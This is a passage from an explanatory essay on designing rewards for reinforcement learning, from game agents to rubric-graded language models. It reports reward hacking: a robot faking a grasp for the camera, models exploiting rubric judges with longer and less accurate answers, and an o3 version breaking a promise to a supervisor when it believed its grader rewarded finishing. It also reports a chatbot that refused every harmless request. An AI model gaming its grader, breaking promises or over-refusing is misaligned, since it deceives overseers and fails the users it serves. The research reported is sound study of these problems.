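where T is the number of minutes played. After 30 minutes, the barracks were worth only 6 × 0.6³, or about 1.3 points. The developers also subtracted the average reward of the opposing team from each hero's reward. If both teams spent the game collecting gold at the same rate, neither gained anything from it. The reward was loosely modelled on potential-based shaping, but without its guarantee. An agent kept its points for gold even after spending it, for example.

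As with AlphaZero, self-play supplied opponents of the right strength. The agents played 80% of their games against the latest version of themselves and the rest against older versions. Training took ten months, with up to 1,536 processors updating the network at once. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, in both games of a best-of-three match. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, though that figure counts 3,140 games that human players abandoned. It played with only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and fixed scripts handled some decisions, such as which items to buy.

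These agents show that hand-written measures can remain useful under heavy optimisation. They spent months learning to collect gold, gain experience and destroy buildings, all of which help a team win, and they still played to win.

Berner and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the agents received a reward only for the final result. To make that reward count early in a game, they lengthened the period over which the agents valued future rewards from three minutes to an hour. The agents learned much more slowly than with the full reward, but to the researchers' surprise they still reached a skill rating of 155. On that scale, random play scores 0, a scripted program that can beat beginners scores about 100, and the version that beat OG scores 254. The experiment shows that the agents could start learning without the extra rewards, presumably because self-play gave even beginner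 agents a fair chance of winning. The run was too small to show whether a win-only reward could have produced a champion.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

In Minecraft, players gather materials and build things in a randomly generated world. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make tools, mine stone, smelt iron and craft an iron pickaxe, which takes an experienced person about 20 minutes. The task has no opponent who could make it easier at the start. The agents that succeeded all received milestone rewards, which are bonuses for each item along the way.

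Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, found that milestones were not enough when the agent used an ordinary mouse and keyboard. Collecting a single log takes 60 consecutive attack actions, even for an agent that is already facing a tree. If a random policy attacks half the time, it succeeds with a probability of

(1/2)⁶⁰ ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹⁹

An untrained network earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably. The easiest milestones were themselves too rare.

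The OpenAI researchers used videos of people playing. Such videos don't record which keys the player pressed, so the researchers paid people to play while software logged their actions. They trained a model on these recordings to infer actions from video, then used it to label about 70,000 hours of internet footage. A second network learned to predict a player's next action. Training the largest version took nine days on 720 graphics processors.

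An agent that started from this kind of model and trained with reinforcement learning learned to make furnaces but never smelted iron, probably because the model almost never did so before that training. When the researchers first trained the model further on videos of the early game, the agent collected diamonds in almost 20% of ten-minute games, compared with 15% for human players given the same goal. It crafted a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games, compared with 12% for people. The researchers also penalised the agent for moving too far from the model it had started with. Without this penalty, it forgot skills needed later in the game before they had earned any reward, and it progressed no further than wooden items.

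*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamerV3, an agent that found diamonds in Minecraft without training on human recordings. The agent learns a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will see and what reward it will get, and then practises on sequences that the model generates. In each game, it earned 1 point the first time it obtained each of 12 items, from a log to a diamond, plus tiny adjustments for lost and restored health. The agent found diamonds within 100 million steps in all ten training runs, each of which took nine days on one graphics processor.

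The task was easier than Baker and colleagues' version. DreamerV3 could craft an item with a single action, and the researchers made blocks break faster because a randomly acting policy could not feasibly learn to hold a button for hundreds of steps. This removed the obstacle that had stopped the untrained network at the first tree. The 2023 preprint *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* reports that diamonds were still rare, appearing in 0.4% of games at the end of training. Three standard algorithms earned average returns of 5.1 to 7.1 on the same task, compared with 9.1 for DreamerV3, so even ordinary methods could collect the early milestones once the controls were simpler.

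DreamerV3 learned mainly from predicting its observations. Its performance fell much further when the researchers stopped the prediction signal from shaping the model than when they stopped the reward signal from doing so. This qualifies the argument's second premise, because a learner whose reward never varies can't tell which actions are better, but it can still learn how its environment works and use that knowledge once a reward appears. A world model can't replace the reward, however. DreamerV3 scored 1,852 on Montezuma's Revenge, well below the average human player.

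Its successor, Dreamer 4, returned to using human data. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a world model on 2,541 hours of recorded human play and let the agent practise only inside that model. The agent used a mouse and keyboard and followed a fixed sequence of prompts specifying which item to pursue next. It performed better after this practice than when it only copied people, with larger gains on harder items.

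| | Video PreTraining | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human play | About 70,000 hours of video | None | 2,541 hours |
| Practice in the real game | 1.3 million games | 100 million steps | None |
| Controls | Mouse and keyboard | Simplified | Mouse and keyboard |
| Length of a game | 10 minutes | Up to 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Games with a diamond | Almost 20% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The success rates are not directly comparable because the controls and time limits differ. But the agent with the most human data and the most practice was by far the most reliable, even though its games were the shortest.

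### How much help the agents had

Some writers on AI alignment argue that every apparent success with a sparse or distant reward depends on a large amount of implicit structure, such as a powerful world model. They compare real training with an imaginary computer that needs only the reward because it can test every possible policy and keep the best one. They argue that any practical learner needs something to narrow its search, and that without it, finding a policy that earns a distant reward is nearly impossible.

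Others reply that learning a model of the environment is a central part of reinforcement learning, so a success that relies on one is still a success for the method. They add that structure need not determine what an agent discovers, since nobody could work out the strategies of a program like AlphaZero by reading its code. The critics accept the point about AlphaZero, and both sides agree that a completely unguided search would fail. They disagree more about future methods that might build world models or shape rewards automatically. The critics would count these as further guidance, while their opponents see them as a way for reinforcement learning to solve hard problems without human help.

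If every kind of help counts as structure, no result could contradict the claim. The claim is more useful if it distinguishes help that people provide from help that an agent obtains for itself. DreamerV3 learned its world model from its own experience, but people chose the 12 items and simplified the controls. AlphaZero discovered its own strategies, but it needed the exact rules of the game to look ahead. Go-Explore found its own demonstrations using a simulator that could save and restore any state.

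The original argument allows for sources of information other than the reward, such as an agent's observations, so a world model learned from those observations is consistent with its conclusion. AlphaZero and OpenAI Five are harder cases for the argument. AlphaZero's sparse reward was enough once it had self-play and search, and OpenAI Five's hand-written reward kept working under enormous optimisation.

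### What would carry over to email

Self-play works because the rules determine a winner even when both players are terrible. If two random typists each wrote Ana a reply, she would reject both, and no rule could determine which was better. Matching the agent with an equal opponent would therefore leave the reward from her verdicts just as sparse.

Resets would be easy, since a program can restore any half-written draft. But Go-Explore also has to recognise when two states are similar, and for drafts that takes much of the knowledge the agent was supposed to learn. A program that saved every draft that looked new would mostly collect different kinds of meaningless text.

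Milestones would help with some parts of the task. A program can detect whether the agent has opened the shared folder, just as it can detect an iron pickaxe in a player's inventory. A program that judges whether a sentence answers Ana's question or might annoy her is much harder to write. Some Minecraft tasks, such as building an attractive house, also lack a simple reward function.

Judging success in the games also took almost no human effort. Baker and colleagues' agent played 1.3 million games after learning from human video. Ana would need nearly eleven years to judge that many emails at one a minute, eight hours every working day.

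The agents also didn't have to behave like people to succeed. OpenAI Five moved its heroes around the map far more than human teams do and attacked more readily when a hero was close to death. Neither habit mattered as long as it won. In the robot experiment, some of Go-Explore's solutions placed the object gently on the shelf and others threw it there, and both earned the same reward. Similarly, a reward that checked only whether Ana got the right day and a working link would be the same for a rude email as for a polite one.

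## Writing a reward for language, usefulness and politeness

To reward polite emails over rude ones, designers need a way to measure politeness. The argument's third premise is that designers who want a denser reward must find intermediate measures they can compute. A program can easily count gold or detect an iron pickaxe. To measure the qualities of a good email, researchers have tried overlap with human writing, formulas for good conversation, politeness classifiers and, most recently, written criteria that a language model applies.

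### Why counting polite words fails

Suppose a designer gives a reply one point for each "please", "thank you", "kindly" and "appreciate". This reply to Ana's questions about Friday and the slides scores 4: "Thank you for your message. I would appreciate it if you could kindly check the folder before asking, please." A reply that links to the slides and says "Friday at ten works, and the slides are here. See you then!" scores 0. Ana would choose the second, because the first tells her off and answers neither question.

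The designer could subtract a point for "before asking", but that phrase is harmless in "I should have checked with you before asking the whole team". Much of what makes a sentence polite lies outside the sentence. In *Politeness* (1987), the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson proposed that the amount of politeness an act calls for depends on a sum:

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between the two people, P is the listener's power over the speaker, and R is how much the act imposes on the listener in their culture. "Send me the slides" is fine between colleagues who swap files all day but brusque to a new client. A program given only the text must score the message the same in both cases.

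Politeness also competes with honesty and informativeness. If Ana asks whether her slides are ready for a client, and the fourth one shows last year's budget, "They look great!" is kind but will embarrass her in the meeting. "Slide 4 is wrong" is honest but curt. In *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020) modelled a speaker who balances giving accurate information, making the listener feel good and appearing to care about both. In their study, people asked to be both honest and kind about a poor performance tended to choose indirect phrases such as "It wasn't amazing". A reward for kind words alone is highest for flattery. If a designer adds a reward for accuracy, they have to decide how much weight to give each, and the right balance is different for a colleague's budget than for a child's drawing.

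### Word overlap as a reward

Researchers in translation and summarisation already had formulas that score text automatically. BLEU, used for translation, and ROUGE, used for summaries, compare a program's output with a reference that a person wrote. The simplest version of ROUGE is

ROUGE-1 recall = (reference words that also appear in the output) / (words in the reference)

A simple reward for language scores a reply by the share of a reference reply's words that it contains. If the reference is "Friday at ten works", then "Friday at ten never works" gets a perfect score and "Sure, let's do that" gets 0. Counting pairs of neighbouring words instead lowers the wrong reply's score only to two thirds.

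A reward like this is fairly dense even for the random typist. Suppose the reference contains 20 different tokens and the typist picks 20 at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. The chance of matching at least one is

1 − (1 − 20/50,000)²⁰ ≈ 0.008

or about one reply in 125, compared with about one in 10⁶⁴ for a reply that satisfies Ana. But someone must first write a good answer to every message in the training set.

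Even with this denser reward, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, first trained their network to predict human text and then gradually switched to reinforcement learning on BLEU or ROUGE. They argued that a policy that started out random would take far too long to improve because it must choose among thousands of words at every step.

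Training a summariser to score higher can make its summaries less readable. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017), Paulus, Xiong and Socher compared three ways of training a summariser. Reinforcement learning on ROUGE alone produced the highest ROUGE score but the summaries that human judges found least readable. Combining it with ordinary text prediction gave a slightly lower score and the most readable summaries.

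### Formulas for good conversation

A conversation has many acceptable next lines, so overlap with a single reference is an even poorer guide. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, wrote a reward from general ideas about what keeps a conversation going. Their chatbot had learned from film subtitles and tended to give dull answers such as "I don't know". The new reward was

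r = 0.25 r₁ + 0.25 r₂ + 0.5 r₃

The term r₁ penalised lines likely to draw one of a short list of dull responses, r₂ penalised a speaker for repeating itself, and r₃ rewarded lines that fitted the conversation so far. Two copies of the chatbot then practised by talking to each other. Their conversations lasted 4.48 turns on average, compared with 3.40 for the best version without this training. Human judges preferred the new chatbot's conversations 72% of the time and the old one's 12%. For single replies, they preferred the new chatbot 40% of the time and the old one 36%.

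The formula clearly helped, but people had written only part of it. The researchers calculated all three terms with networks trained on human dialogue, for instance to estimate how likely a line was to get the reply "I have no idea". None of the terms measured whether a reply was useful or polite.

Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Polite Dialogue Generation Without Parallel Data*, trained a classifier on requests from Wikipedia that people had rated for politeness, then used its score as a reward for a chatbot that had learned from film dialogue. Human judges found the chatbot's replies more polite and no worse in quality. The classifier usually gave reasonable scores to film dialogue, but it sometimes rated neutral lines, such as "they were in a car accident", as strongly polite or rude.

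In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) looked for politeness and interest in people's reactions instead. Their rewards included the sentiment of what users typed, signs of laughter and the length of the conversation. These signals take no extra effort to collect, but their meaning depends on the task. If Ana gets a good answer, her conversation ends after one message, whereas a vague answer could easily lead to three more.

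All these systems started from models trained on human text, so they provide evidence about whether a formula can improve a program that already writes sentences, but not about whether it could teach a program to write them.

### A backflip in 900 judgements

A backflip is easy to recognise but hard to define. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do a backflip using only human judgements. The robot began by moving randomly. From time to time, a person watched two clips of it, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one closer to a backflip.

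A network learned to predict a reward for each moment from these choices. If r₁ and r₂ are the total predicted rewards of two clips, the method assumes that

P(the person prefers clip 1) = e^{r₁} / (e^{r₁} + e^{r₂})

so a lead of 2 points corresponds to a probability of about 88%. Reinforcement learning then trained the robot to maximise the predicted reward, while the person kept judging new clips.

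The robot learned to flip repeatedly and land upright after about 900 judgements, which took less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), it accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice in that time. For comparison, the authors of that post spent two hours writing a reward by hand:

reward = backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint effort + 0.05 × backward speed)

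Joint effort is high when the robot pushes its joints in the direction they are already moving. This formula produced backflips too, but OpenAI called them "a lot less elegant". The formula therefore missed some of the stunt's style. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from one stunt and the people who wrote the formula also judged the result.

Human judgement also helped on tasks that already had a reward. With 700 comparisons per task, agents nearly matched those trained on the true reward across eight simulated robot tasks. On one of them, evaluators favoured clips in which a four-legged robot stood upright, which guided learning better than the existing hand-written bonus for standing upright. In the racing game Enduro, random exploration rarely leads to overtaking another car, so evaluators shaped the reward by giving the agent credit for getting closer to one, even if it did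 not overtake.

Learning a reward from human judgments works when people can see that one failure is better than another. They can tell that half a backflip is closer to a backflip than a fall on the face is, but two pages of random typing are equally bad.

A reward learned from judgements also has gaps. One robot learned to place its hand between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding lines that helped evaluators judge depth. When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

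A learned reward may also need to take earlier events into account. *Preference Transformer* (2023) describes a Hopper that learned double backflips from 300 human judgements, using a reward model that considered the preceding movements. A model that considered only the current moment failed because it couldn't count rotations. A reward for Ana's email also needs earlier context, since whether "as I said" is rude depends on what the sender said before.

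### Summaries that people prefer

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, made a larger comparison, this time with language. They took models that had learned from a large body of text, trained them further on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, and then collected about 65,000 human comparisons between pairs of summaries. A reward model learned to predict people's choices. The summariser's reward for a summary y of a post x was

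R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where r is the reward model's score and π₀ is the summariser before reinforcement learning. The second term penalises the policy for moving too far from its starting point, as Jaques and colleagues had done.

People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time. They preferred those from a model ten times as large, which had only learned to imitate human summaries, 43% of the time. The rate was about 65% for a feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters, after the researchers adjusted for its longer summaries.

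ROUGE predicted these preferences poorly, and it got worse as the summaries improved. For pairs of summaries from the imitation-trained models, it matched people's choices about 57% of the time. For pairs from a feedback-trained model, it matched them about 50% of the time, no better than chance, while the learned reward still matched them 62% of the time.

The researchers also tested how far optimizing each measure would improve the summaries. They generated many summaries of a post, kept the one with the highest score, and asked people to judge it. With ROUGE, quality stopped improving sooner and at a much lower level than with the learned reward. A low limit is to be expected with ROUGE, because the only way to be sure of a perfect overlap score is to reproduce the reference, and people already preferred the best model's summaries to the references.

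Word overlap also doesn't measure who did what. If a summary swaps the people in "my sister lent my boss money", it contains the same words, so its ROUGE-1 score doesn't change. When the researchers swapped roles in this way, their larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time.

The learned reward also failed when it was optimised too heavily. People preferred the summaries after light optimisation, but with further optimisation quality fell, until a higher predicted reward went with a worse summary. The reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, while the larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. Human judgement gave a better measure than the formula, but collecting it took thousands of hours of paid work, and the reward still needed a penalty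 to keep the policy close to ordinary writing.

### Tasks without a reward function

BASALT, a Minecraft competition that began in 2021, used no reward functions. Its organisers asked for agents that could find a cave, make a waterfall, build an animal pen in a village and build a house in the village's style. A player's inventory shows whether they have an iron pickaxe, but not whether a house suits its village. The organisers described each task in a few lines, supplied recordings of people doing it, and had human judges compare videos of the results.

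The 2021 winners, Goecks and colleagues, still did much of the work by hand. Their agent learned to move around by copying people and to recognise scenes from human labels, and a hand-written program selected its next step. They designed the agent's plan themselves, and no one had to turn the judges' taste into a number.

In video games, however, hand-written formulas have captured some human-like behaviour. In *Navigation Turing Test*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) showed people videos of a character moving through a commercial game, and viewers could tell human players from agents trained by reinforcement learning. In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) added hand-written terms to an agent's reward to make its movement look more human. Viewers could not reliably distinguish this agent from a person, although they could still pick out the earlier kinds of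 agent.

In this case, designers did turn a vague human quality into a reward that an agent could learn from, but the task was favourable. Agents could already learn to reach the destination, and a program can use the game's own data to calculate how a character turns and moves. The character also had nothing to communicate. A viewer can accept a walk as human without knowing why the person is walking, but Ana has to consider what she asked in order to judge a reply.

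### Written criteria with a model as the judge

People now hand-design rewards by writing criteria in ordinary language and letting a language model decide whether a response meets them. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues took an early step in this direction with Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). They broke good conduct into detailed rules, such as a ban on threats. People judged whether Sparrow had broken particular rules, and a reward model learned to predict those judgements. When people tried to make the finished chatbot break a rule, it did so in 8% of conversations. For factual questions, it cited evidence correctly 78% of the time.

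Sparrow's rules relied on more than 14,000 conversations that people had labelled. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, replaced most of that labour with a language model. OpenAI wanted its chatbot to decline dangerous requests briefly and without moralising, and to answer harmless ones. The researchers split this policy into yes-or-no statements, such as "Response contains a short apology" or a statement that the response criticises the user's values. A grader model estimated the probability φᵢ that each statement was true, and the total reward was

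R = R_pref + Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ

R_pref is an ordinary reward model trained on people's preferences for helpful answers. A short program chose the weights wᵢ so that good responses outranked bad ones in a set of artificial examples. The researchers labelled only 518 responses by hand, to check and improve the grader's instructions.

They compared this with a chatbot trained on human safety ratings. The table shows how researchers on the team judged the responses without knowing which model had written them. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns.

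| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Harmless requests answered | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The human ratings also had problems. Some raters favoured replies that gave an American suicide hotline, which is no use to someone in another country. The first chatbot trained on the ratings refused every harmless request in the test, because the data had too few examples of needless refusals rated as bad. The researchers had to repair the data before making the comparison above, whereas with written rules they could have changed a line of text.

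The rules did less well on tone. In a test with smaller models, the chatbot trained on human ratings refused in the ideal style 94% of the time, compared with 77% for the one trained on rules and 0% for the one trained only to be helpful. An automatic grader based on the same statements judged the style, which should if anything have favoured the rules. Mu and colleagues also expect rules to be harder to write for subjective tasks, such as writing a good essay, and suggest using human preferences for qualities like overall coherence.

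### A separate checklist for every question

The same few rules can cover thousands of dangerous requests. Useful answers vary much more, so Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave every question its own checklist, or rubric. They had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, using a reference answer as a guide. Each criterion j has a weight wⱼ, and a judge model decides whether the response meets it (cⱼ = 1) or not (cⱼ = 0):

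r = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

This reward can distinguish between failures that an all-or-nothing verdict would score the same. If Ana rejects eight replies, some may still have the right day and others the right link. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) presents rubrics as dense rewards in this sense. But random strings would fail every criterion, so a rubric gives a dense reward only to a policy that can already write.

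Gunjal and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. In their best version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark. That version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on a judge's mark without a rubric, and 7% higher on a multiple-choice science test. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

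A further experiment compared different sources for the rubric, training on 3,500 medical questions.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a model, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

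GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was the judge both during training and in the main HealthBench tests, so some of the gain could come from learning what that judge accepts. The multiple-choice gain is smaller but harder to explain this way.

Rubrics can also supplement automatic checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that used automatic checks for problems with one right answer and rubrics for open-ended questions. The combination did better than either alone.

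### How models exploit a rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), also at Scale AI, later tested how far such gains can be trusted. They trained models on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met, and a panel of three stronger models checked the same responses.

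With GPT-4o-mini as the medical judge, all three panel members rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. The judge's scores kept rising throughout training. With the better judge, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made similar kinds of errors. They gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, implied a claim without stating it, or matched only the general topic.

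A more accurate judge solved only part of the problem. The panel preferred the model trained with the better judge on 85.8% of medical questions when it compared answers using the rubric, but preferred the original, untrained model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

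Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the content of the rubrics was responsible. About 90% of the weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to checking accuracy or avoiding faults. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. The responses grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Each training run used a single random seed, and the evidence about the rubrics' content is only a correlation. The panel consisted of language models, although it agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other.

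Adding up a rubric's points can also rank a worse reply above a better one. Suppose Ana's rubric gives 1 point each for the right day and a working link, and 0.3 each for a greeting, her name, thanks and a friendly ending. A warm reply with the right day but no link scores 2.2 out of 3.2, or 0.69. A bare reply with the day and the link scores 2 out of 3.2, or 0.63. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this problem, in which a response makes up for a missing essential by meeting easier criteria. One remedy is to group criteria so that a response earns their points only if it meets all of them. If the day and the link form a single item worth 2 points, the warm reply falls to 0.38 and the bare one stays at 0.63.

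Other remedies address the judge's biases. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random error. The biases include higher scores for long answers, flattery and responses that declare their own success. Training raises the score through whichever part is easier to increase. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly omitting some criteria at each step so that the rubric varies during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes finding and repairing a rubric's faults before training begins.

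### Learning to please the grader

Besides learning the weaknesses of one rubric, a model may learn the more general habit of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is difficult to detect because, as long as the grader rewards helpfulness, a model whose goal is to help Ana will write the same email as one whose goal is a high mark.

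The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two motives by changing what a model believed about its grader. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented articles and memos in which the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. For another copy, they reversed the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but later found that it needed the tool to finish the task.

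| Version of o3 | Broke its promise if it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise if it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Late in the run, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it thought would earn a reward. The same trend appeared more weakly in trivial choices of coding style. To check the method, the researchers applied it to models they had deliberately trained to please users, developers or graders. On short coding tasks, it identified the right group every time.

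*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model can exploit a faulty test out of habit without reasoning about its grader, and a reward-seeker can behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour. But the two seem related. In a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to cheat on tests, the tendency to side with the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

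These experiments used coding tasks, so they don't establish that training on a politeness rubric has the same effect. If it did, improving the rubric would not be enough. The agent might write politely to Ana only while it believed that its grader valued politeness, and it would still get full marks on every test with such a grader.

### Where a rubric's knowledge comes from

In a minute or two, a designer could write a rubric asking for a reply that answers both of Ana's questions, includes a working link and doesn't scold her. This doesn't contradict the third premise, even though the rubric seems to be a dense, hand-designed reward for usefulness and politeness, because the premise requires a reward that a program can compute. A program can't compute "doesn't scold her" without already knowing a great deal about language.

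Mu and colleagues measured how much this depends on the grader by testing models of four sizes on the yes-or-no statements in their rules. The smallest was right 44% of the time, the next two 68% and 75%, and the largest, comparable in size to GPT-4, 94%. The written rules are therefore of little use without a grader that has learned enough from human text to apply them.

The rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues also needed knowledge about each question. Model-written rubrics led to a score of 32.0% without a reference answer and 35.9% with one, which was slightly better than the score with human-written rubrics. Expert knowledge could come from either the criteria or the reference answers, but leaving it out lowered the score.

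Hand-written rewards can also depend on machinery that their designers didn't write for the purpose. The reward for OpenAI Five relied on the game's software to report each kill and each unit of gold. But the rules of the game define a unit of gold exactly, so the software's count can't be wrong. A judge that scores text for a scolding tone has no exact definition to apply. Its standard comes from the human writing it was trained on, and its scores can be wrong in ways that a policy learns to exploit.

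Rubrics show that a designer can write a useful, dense reward for such qualities, which refutes a strong version of the premise. They don't refute the argument's conclusion, because the judge gets the extra information from human text. Some of the original difficulty also remains for the designer. The reply alone doesn't show whether Ana is a close colleague or a new client, so the designer also has to give the judge the earlier correspondence with her.

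## What changes when the agent has already learned from human text

The agents that researchers train with rubrics, like their judges, have already learned from human text. They start as base models, which learn to predict human text before any reinforcement learning, so their first attempts are far better than the random typist's. A reward that would be hopeless for the typist can therefore be usable for these agents.

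### A signal at every token

To train a base model, engineers show it text that people wrote and adjust its parameters to make that text more likely. For a reply y to a message x, they increase

log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

The training loss has one term for every token. If a person wrote "Friday at ten works", the model is trained to predict "ten" after "Friday at", which raises the probability of "ten" however small it was. Even a model that gives every token a probability of one in 50,000 gets about 312 bits of information from a 20-token human reply, whereas an agent acting at random gets almost none from a sparse reward.

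Training on text also changes where reinforcement learning starts. Suppose that at each of 20 positions, the model gives 90% of its probability to tokens that keep the reply on course. Its chance of writing a reply that Ana accepts is then

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

compared with about 10⁻⁶⁴ for the random agent. Nearly two thirds of groups of eight attempts would contain both successes and failures. If the model puts only 70% of its probability on suitable tokens, it succeeds about once in 1,250 attempts, which is slow but not hopeless. The model doesn't need to have seen Ana's message before, as long as it has learned how people answer messages like it.

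### Coverage

Coverage is the probability that a starting model already gives to good responses. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a more detailed measure, the coverage profile. It compares a model π̂ with a distribution π of good responses:

Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = P[ π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N ]

Here x is a random prompt and y is a response drawn from π. The profile is the probability that the model is at least N times less likely than π to produce y, so a lower value is better.

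For example, suppose an expert would send one particular reply to each of 100 messages, and the model gives that reply a probability above 1% for 95 of them. Cov₁₀₀ is then 0.05. If the model generates 500 replies to any one of those 95 messages, the expert's reply will almost certainly be among them. The other five messages may require many more.

The Best-of-N method draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Chen and colleagues proved that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for it to succeed. They make a weaker claim about reinforcement learning, where researchers think some form of coverage is also necessary but understand the case less well.

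The main theorem concerns why predicting text produces good coverage. Engineers usually judge a base model by its cross-entropy, which measures how badly it predicts text on average, but cross-entropy can be a poor guide to coverage. Suppose one email in 1,000 opens with "Righto". A model trained on 500 emails may never have seen the word and may give it a probability of zero. Its cross-entropy is then infinite, even though it misses only one email in 1,000. More generally, the gap between the model's predictions and the true distribution can grow in proportion to the length of the text. The theorem's limit on the coverage profile does not explicitly depend on length, and it shrinks as the model sees more examples.

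The proof assumes that the model can represent the distribution it learns from, and the result is useful only if the training text contains good responses to the task. A model trained only on rude emails could have excellent coverage of its training data but almost no coverage of what Ana wants.

### One film quotation and one maths problem

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested how much the starting probability matters. They rewarded models for producing one exact string, the film line that compares life to a box of chocolates, without capitals or punctuation. The sparse reward was 0 unless the response contained the whole string. The dense reward was

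1 − D/n

where D is the number of single-character changes that would turn the response into the target, and n is the length of whichever is longer. The table shows how often four models from Alibaba's Qwen family produced the line.

| Model | Before training | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | Over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
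| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

These models differ in more than their starting rates, so the researchers also made two copies of each. They trained one copy to produce the line, which gave it a starting success rate between 8% and 43%. The sparse reward then raised every such copy above 92%. They trained the other copy to avoid the line, and it started at 0.00% and never produced the line under either reward.

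The dense reward helped models that rarely produced the line, but not those that never produced it. It also gave near misses almost full reward; writing "you're" with its apostrophe fails the exact test but scores about 0.99. Clay and colleagues suggest that this is why the copies that had practised matched the exact line less often with the dense reward than with the sparse one.

The second test used a problem from the 2025 AIME, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy

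12x² − xy − 6y² = 0

The left side factorises into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y). Either 4x = 3y, which has 51 solutions in the range, or 3x = −2y, which has 67. Both lists include (0, 0), so the answer is 51 + 67 − 1 = 117.

The sparse reward went only to attempts that answered 117. For the dense reward, a language model with 32 billion parameters checked which of five steps each attempt completed. Starting a valid factorisation earned 0.05, for instance, and subtracting the duplicate earned 0.25. An attempt that left out the subtraction and answered 118 earned 0.6 in total, while one that answered 117 earned 1. The researchers deducted points for repeating steps or failing to mark a final answer.

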